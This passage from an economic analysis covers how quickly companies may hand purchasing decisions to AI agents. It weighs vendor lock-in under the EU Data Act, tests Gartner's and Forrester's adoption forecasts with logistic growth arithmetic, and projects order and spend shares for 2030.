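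This would help the factory only a little. If €10,000 of the €150,000 was the old vendor's exit fee, the cost of switching would fall to €140,000 and the payback time from 3.75 years to 3.5. The factory would still have to retrain its staff and reconnect its suppliers. The act also doesn't cover software that a company runs on its own computers, as most of the organizations in the DSAG survey do.

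The act may matter more for companies that stay with their vendor. It requires cloud software providers to offer open interfaces free of charge, including to customers that use two services side by side. A customer that connects an outside agent to a cloud ERP system could argue that this rule makes charges per call unlawful. It is unclear whether regulators would agree, since the act lets providers recover the cost of transferring data between services used side by side, and a vendor would say that it charges for a separate product.

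### Which firms feel it most

Medium-sized companies with an older on-premises ERP system are probably in the worst position. They don't get the vendor's new agents through updates, the Data Act doesn't cover their system, and they buy too little software to negotiate special terms. A company as large as Novartis or AstraZeneca can help design the vendor's agent or insist on connecting another. Small firms with simple cloud software have the least to migrate and can get an agent with the next update, but they will mostly use whichever one the vendor supplies.

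The effect of lock-in also depends on the purchasing step. For small repeat orders, a mediocre agent from the existing vendor works nearly as well as the best one, so lock-in mainly affects whose agent places the order. Negotiation agents can talk to suppliers outside the ERP system and need it only to record the result. Lock-in probably causes the longest delays where an agent has to choose a supplier based on current stock, contracts and past performance, because this step requires the most access to the vendor's records and depends most on the agent's quality.

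## Published forecasts and a projection from the record

Liability, approval limits and software vendors' terms all slow the handover of purchasing decisions, and forecasters have put dates on it. Most published forecasts about buying agents come from Gartner and Forrester, research firms that sell advice to software makers and their customers. The firms rarely state how sure they are, and their forecasts count very different things, so the wording of each forecast matters as much as the number.

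### What the forecasters predict

On 21 October 2025 Gartner predicted that by 2028 "90% of B2B buying will be AI agent intermediated", and that this would push more than $15 trillion of B2B spending through "AI agent exchanges". It defined neither phrase. Its explanation mentions frequent, frictionless sales and much shorter sales cycles, which suggests agents that complete purchases. But according to the conference highlights that Gartner (2025) published, the advice accompanying the forecast was to make products machine-readable, which suppliers would need to do even if agents only searched and compared.

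The forecast became stronger as others repeated it. SiliconANGLE's *Gartner predicts AI will upend job markets* (2025) reports that agents will mediate 90% of purchases, which is close to the original. Digital Commerce 360 reports that agents will handle the purchases, and will also negotiate, contract and carry them out with minimal human intervention. Readers of that version will picture one of the two highest delegation levels.

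Four months earlier, Gartner (2025) had predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or weak risk controls. Its analyst Anushree Verma said most projects at the time were early experiments driven mainly by hype. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI actually did, and that many had renamed their chatbots and RPA tools.

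Both forecasts could come true. A company that starts three projects, each with an independent 40% chance of cancellation, still has a 94% chance of keeping at least one (1 - 0.4³). Cancellations at that rate would slow scaling but hardly reduce the share of firms with an agent. Losing 40% of projects in two and a half years is about 18% a year, lower than the rate of about 31% a year at which independent online exchanges closed after April 2000.

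In a survey of 469 chief executives and other senior executives that ended in late 2025, Gartner (2026) found that 54% said their automation was limited to specific tasks, but only 13% expected to be at that stage by the end of 2028. Another 27% expected their organizations to operate "primarily without human intervention" by then, and 32% expected people to make decisions with help from AI that learns and adapts. Eight in ten thought autonomous business would be the dominant form by 2030.

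These answers describe company-wide ambitions, and the respondents don't usually run the purchasing department. Such plans are a weak guide to actual adoption, as Deloitte's forecast of robotics use in 2023 showed.

Forrester's forecasts are more specific about who decides. It expects agents to "influence" 75% of business purchase decisions by 2027 (Sugue, 2026, *Forrester says AI will shape 75% of B2B buys by 2027*). It also expects fully autonomous buying to stay limited to frequent, low-risk, repeatable purchases, and buyers to double their contacts with people to check AI recommendations. For 2026, Forrester predicted that at least one in five business sellers would have to respond to customers' agents with counteroffers from their own agents. The nearest measurement is Hackett's from late 2025, when 4% of procurement departments had implemented autonomous negotiation and 12% were piloting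 it. A few very large customers could still use agents to negotiate with many sellers, but those sellers' staff can respond without agents.

### Testing the 90%

The logistic formula gives the growth rate r that a forecast implies. Suppose "intermediated" means that firms scale agents, and the starting share is McKinsey's 5% for supply chain work in 2026. With a ceiling of 100%, ln(0.05/0.95) is -2.94 and ln(0.90/0.10) is 2.20. Dividing the difference of 5.14 by two years shows that reaching 90% in that time requires r of about 2.6 a year.

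Surveys of buyers give much higher starting shares. Gartner found that 45% of buyers used AI in a recent purchase in 2025. In Gartner's *Decoding the AI-Influenced B2B Buyer* (2026), 60% of buyers use generative AI "in some form". In Forrester's *B2B Buyers Make Zero-Click Number One*, 94% of business buyers use AI somewhere in the buying process, up from 89% a year earlier.

| Possible meaning of the 90% | Starting share | r needed to reach 90% in 2028 | Years from 10% to 90% |
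|---|---|---|---|
| Firms scale agents | 5% in 2026 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Buyers use generative AI in some form | 60% in 2026 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Buyers use AI in a given purchase | 45% in 2025 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| Buyers use AI somewhere in the process | 94% in 2025 | Already met | |

A rate of 2.6 is more than ten times the 0.12 to 0.25 for electronic orders in American manufacturing and about four times the 0.64 for RPA. Measuring from McKinsey's survey in mid-2026 to December 2028, the latest date that fits Gartner's forecast, lowers the rate only to 2.1. Adoption would climb from 10% to 90% in about two years, compared with the 15 to 30 years Grübler found typical, and every company would have to settle its approval rules and connect its records in that time.

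A rate of 0.8 is fast but not absurd for individual buyers, who need little more than a chatbot account. It would be weak evidence of delegation, though. According to Gartner (2026), buyers used generative AI mainly to gather information on vendors and products, and 69% preferred to check its output with a sales representative. By Forrester's count, buyers had already reached the 90% before Gartner forecast it. Depending on the meaning of "intermediated", the forecast ranges from already met to nearly impossible.

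Gartner's $15 trillion can't be 90% of all business buying, because the total would then be only about $16.7 trillion. Gartner once forecast that online trade would reach $7.29 trillion in 2004, or 7% of all the sales it expected worldwide, which implies total sales of about $104 trillion. Even if consumers accounted for half of that, business buying would already have been about $52 trillion in 2004, three times too large. The two figures are consistent if agents are involved at some point in 90% of purchases but the exchanges carry a much smaller share of spending, which may be what Gartner meant.

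### Gartner's lower forecasts

Some of Gartner's later forecasts are hard to reconcile with the 90%. In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that 60% of enterprises using supply chain software would adopt agentic AI features by 2030, up from 5% in 2025. With a ceiling of 100%, that growth implies an r of about 0.67, almost exactly RPA's scaling rate, and the same curve reaches only 28% in 2028. Adopting a feature is also closer to starting than to scaling, and Gartner expects companies' deployments to lag behind what software makers offer.

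The strictest forecast is in Gibson (2026), *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth*. Gartner expects that by 2030 only 5% of organizations automating their supply chain planning will make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously. Even if those 5% made every decision autonomously and the other 95% came just short of a tenth, the average would be just under 14.5% (0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 10%), and the real figure would presumably be far lower. Planning is broader than purchasing, and Gartner thinks routine decisions such as replenishment are easier to automate than decisions about network design. Still, the forecast is far below 90%.

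Other forecasts fall in between or are more optimistic. In June 2025, Gartner expected agents to make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028. In a procurement forecast quoted in Levelpath's *Gartner® Predicts 2026*, Gartner predicted that AI would divide tasks between people and agents in 30% of organizations by 2030. Levelpath sells procurement software, so it had no reason to pick a discouraging number. More optimistically, Gartner (2026) predicted that software would resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031. That is hard to reconcile with so little autonomous planning unless most disruptions are minor, such as a late truck.

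The difference may partly reflect whom the analysts advise. Daryl Plummer, who introduced the list containing the 90% forecast, heads AI research in Gartner's practice for technology companies, while the 5% forecast comes from its practice for supply chain managers. None of the ten predictions in the next annual list, Gartner (2026), is about business buying, though the omission is not a retraction.

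### A projection from older technologies

A projection can instead start from the 5% of respondents whose organizations are scaling agents and apply the growth rates of older technologies. This assumes that supply chain work is a fair stand-in for purchasing, since McKinsey has no separate category for purchasing.

Early figures can't show where adoption will level off, so the ceiling has to be estimated from other evidence. Electronic orders levelled off at about 68% of manufacturers' shipments, and the share of organizations that had started automating stayed a little above 70% in Deloitte's last two surveys. This makes 70% a reasonable guess. It may be too high for scaling, because only 54% of the mostly very large companies in Hackett's survey used e-procurement software on a large scale after about 25 years. The table therefore repeats the calculation with ceilings of 40% and 90%.

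With a ceiling of 70%, a starting share of 5% gives ln(0.05/0.65) = -2.565. Four years of growth at RPA's rate add 2.56, which brings the logarithm almost to zero, the point at which the share is half the ceiling. The projected share in 2030 is therefore about 35%.

| Growth rate, and where it comes from | 2030, ceiling 40% | 2030, ceiling 70% | 2030, ceiling 90% | 2035, ceiling 40% | 2035, ceiling 70% | 2035, ceiling 90% |
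|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12, electronic orders, 1999–2006 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| 0.25, electronic orders, 2004–2006 | 11% | 12% | 12% | 23% | 30% | 32% |
| 0.38, RPA scaling, 2018 to 2021–22 | 16% | 18% | 19% | 33% | 49% | 58% |
| 0.64, RPA scaling, 2018–2020 | 26% | 35% | 39% | 39% | 67% | 85% |

(The third rate is the middle of the range of 0.32 to 0.43 that Deloitte's longer run of surveys implies.)

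The ceiling on adoption makes little difference in 2030 except at the fastest rate, but it makes a very large difference by 2035. It would be easy to repeat the mistake of a forecaster in 2006 who assumed from a short run of good data that everyone would eventually adopt. The table is much better evidence about 2030 than about 2035.

The projection for 2030 depends at least as much on the starting share, which varies with the companies counted, as on the ceiling. McKinsey's respondents work for larger companies than most people do, and the Census Bureau's figures imply that fewer than about 7% of American firms used AI of any kind for sourcing. If the starting share for all firms is 2%, the EDI and RPA rates give a share of between 3% and 19% in 2030, with a ceiling of 70%. For the very large companies in Hackett's survey, 13% of which reported large-scale use of agents, the same rates give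 between 19% and 52%.

### Reasons to expect more

Over its short record, agent adoption has grown a little faster than adoption in the slower rows of the table. Among large companies in McKinsey's surveys, the share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, an r of 0.59 with a ceiling of 100%. At smaller companies it stayed flat. In Hackett's figures, large-scale use of generative AI in procurement rose from 4% in late 2024 to 12% a year later, an r of about 1.2. One year of growth is a weak basis for a forecast. RPA's share at scale doubled between 2018 and 2019, an r of 0.74, but three years later it had stopped at 13%.

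Agents should also spread faster than EDI did because buyers don't need suppliers' consent to use them. Model improvements help adoption too, since an agent can become more accurate whenever its maker replaces the model, whereas a software robot didn't improve unless somebody rebuilt it. The purchasing experiments used models from 2025, so current models probably make fewer errors than those experiments found.

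Software vendors will also add agents quickly. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Two months earlier, it had predicted that 33% would include agentic AI by 2028. The definitions may differ, but the change suggests that Gartner is not understating the trend. These forecasts cover only the start of adoption, however. Gartner (2025) also expects that by 2030, half of the supply chain products that span several functions will use agents to carry out decisions autonomously, but a company can own such a product for years without turning that function on.

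### Reasons to expect less

When a company lets an AI agent pick a supplier, it hands over authority, which EDI and RPA hardly did, and it has to decide who answers for the result. Most companies have not finished this work. In the Gartner survey of 213 procurement executives that Gibson describes, 23% had fully redesigned their core processes, 23% had fully redesigned procurement roles to account for AI, and 18% had fully defined when AI may act alone. *Chief procurement officers stalling on required AI role redesign* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 63% of senior procurement leaders expect AI to improve performance significantly within three years, but only 25% have redesigned jobs because of it.

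Magnus Bergfors, a Gartner analyst, concludes that "AI agent capabilities will outrun procurement's ability to use them." In support, Gartner reports that readiness accounts for 65% of the difference in the value procurement organizations get from AI. Among organizations with high readiness, 36% report high value, against 13% of the rest. The direction of cause is uncertain, because a department that gets good results from a first agent has a reason to redesign its processes. Executives also judged both their readiness and their results themselves. But the finding agrees with Deloitte's surveys of RPA, in each of which fragmented processes were the main barrier to scaling.

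Poor records also slow adoption. A summary in Raindrop's *Gartner® Research Predicts 2026 Procurement Taking Steps to Become AI First* names old processes and unreliable data as the main obstacles in the near term. Raindrop sells procurement software and has little to gain from repeating this if it wants to sell agents. Large purchases also involve more people than an agent can easily replace. The typical business purchase now involves 13 people inside the buying company, according to Forrester (2026), and procurement's influence is growing. An agent may save the buyer time without shortening the time the other twelve need to agree.

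Weak savings could also lead to some of the predicted cancellations. Procurement chiefs told Gartner that AI was delivering less value in purchasing costs and commercial outcomes than in other areas. Many companies judge their purchasing departments by savings, so a chief who can't show any may lose the budget for agents before the other benefits appear.

### Two records of forecasting

The forecasts made in 2000 are a good reason to discount the 90% forecast. Gartner and Forrester correctly predicted that companies would order electronically, but they were badly wrong about how soon this would happen and about e-marketplaces being the way companies would do it.

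Forecasts of how many firms will start using a technology have sometimes been more accurate. Deloitte's 2017 forecast of the share of organizations that would start using robotic process automation (RPA) by 2020 was within one percentage point, though a looser definition helped.

The two records cover different kinds of change. A single company can start using software in a few months, whereas the share of orders on e-marketplaces depended on thousands of buyers and suppliers changing whom they dealt with. Scaling up AI agents falls in between, because a company can do it without its suppliers but needs its approvers, IT staff and auditors.

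It seems right to forecast large gains in what agents can do but to be much more cautious about how quickly organizations will let them do it. As agents improve, a company can sensibly let them place larger orders without approval, but it still has to write its rules, clean its supplier list and persuade its finance director.

An r of about 0.5 looks like a reasonable middle estimate for scaling agents in purchasing, with 0.25 and 0.8 as plausible limits. The middle estimate is a little below the current rate for agents in general at large companies and above RPA's rate over the longer period. With a start of 5% and a ceiling of 70%, the low, middle and high rates give 12%, 25% and 46% of firms in 2030. Even the high rate gives only 19% in 2028, the target year of Gartner's forecast.

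These limits are judgements and can't be derived statistically from the data. The range should also have a longer tail on the high side. If AI systems begin to take over whole office jobs before 2030, a company might hand over most of a purchasing department at once instead of adding an agent to its software, and the adoption rates of EDI and RPA would then be no guide.

McKinsey's next survey will provide an early test. The 5% should become about 6% in 2027 if r is 0.25, about 8% if r is 0.5, and about 10% if r is 0.8. With some 1,700 respondents, sampling error alone is more than a percentage point either way, so one more survey could distinguish an r of 0.25 from 0.8, but probably not either from 0.5.

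### From firms to orders and money

The share of orders that agents handle depends on the share of firms that use them and on how many orders each firm hands over. No survey measures the second number, so the table uses guesses for it. The table counts orders in which an agent carries out the purchase at the third delegation level (act after approval) or higher, and excludes conventional replenishment software and EDI.

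| In 2030 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms scaling agents in purchasing | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| Share of those firms' orders that agents handle | 10% | 35% | 65% |
| Order share | 1% | 9% | 29% |
| Share of those firms' spending that agents handle | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Spend share | 0.1% | 1.3% | 11% |

The middle column is based partly on the paint company's order sizes. By the lognormal estimate, lines up to ten times the median make up 87% of all lines and 19% of the money. An agent that handled 40% of them would handle 35% of all lines and about 8% of the money. The table uses 5% because the lognormal estimate probably understates how concentrated spending is. The 25% in the high column is the share Vodafone once hoped its platform would handle.

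The columns treat all firms as equal in size. Large companies scale agents more often and buy far more, so weighting firms by what they buy would raise both shares. If the firms that scale agents bought twice as much as the average firm, the middle spend share would be about 2.5%. Allowing for this, an order share of about 10% in 2030 seems most likely, with anything from 1% to 30% possible. The spend share is very uncertain. The best guess is between 1% and 3%, but it could be anywhere from about 0.1% to somewhat over 10%.

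Consumer shopping is a useful check on the high end. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) forecasts that AI-driven commerce will grow from about 3% of American online retail sales in 2026 to 15% in 2030, which implies r of about 0.44 with a ceiling of 100%. The forecast excludes in-store purchases. It would be surprising if companies moved their spending to agents faster than consumers do, because shoppers have no approval limits, auditors or supplier contracts, and most of a company's money goes on the large contracts that it will hand over last.
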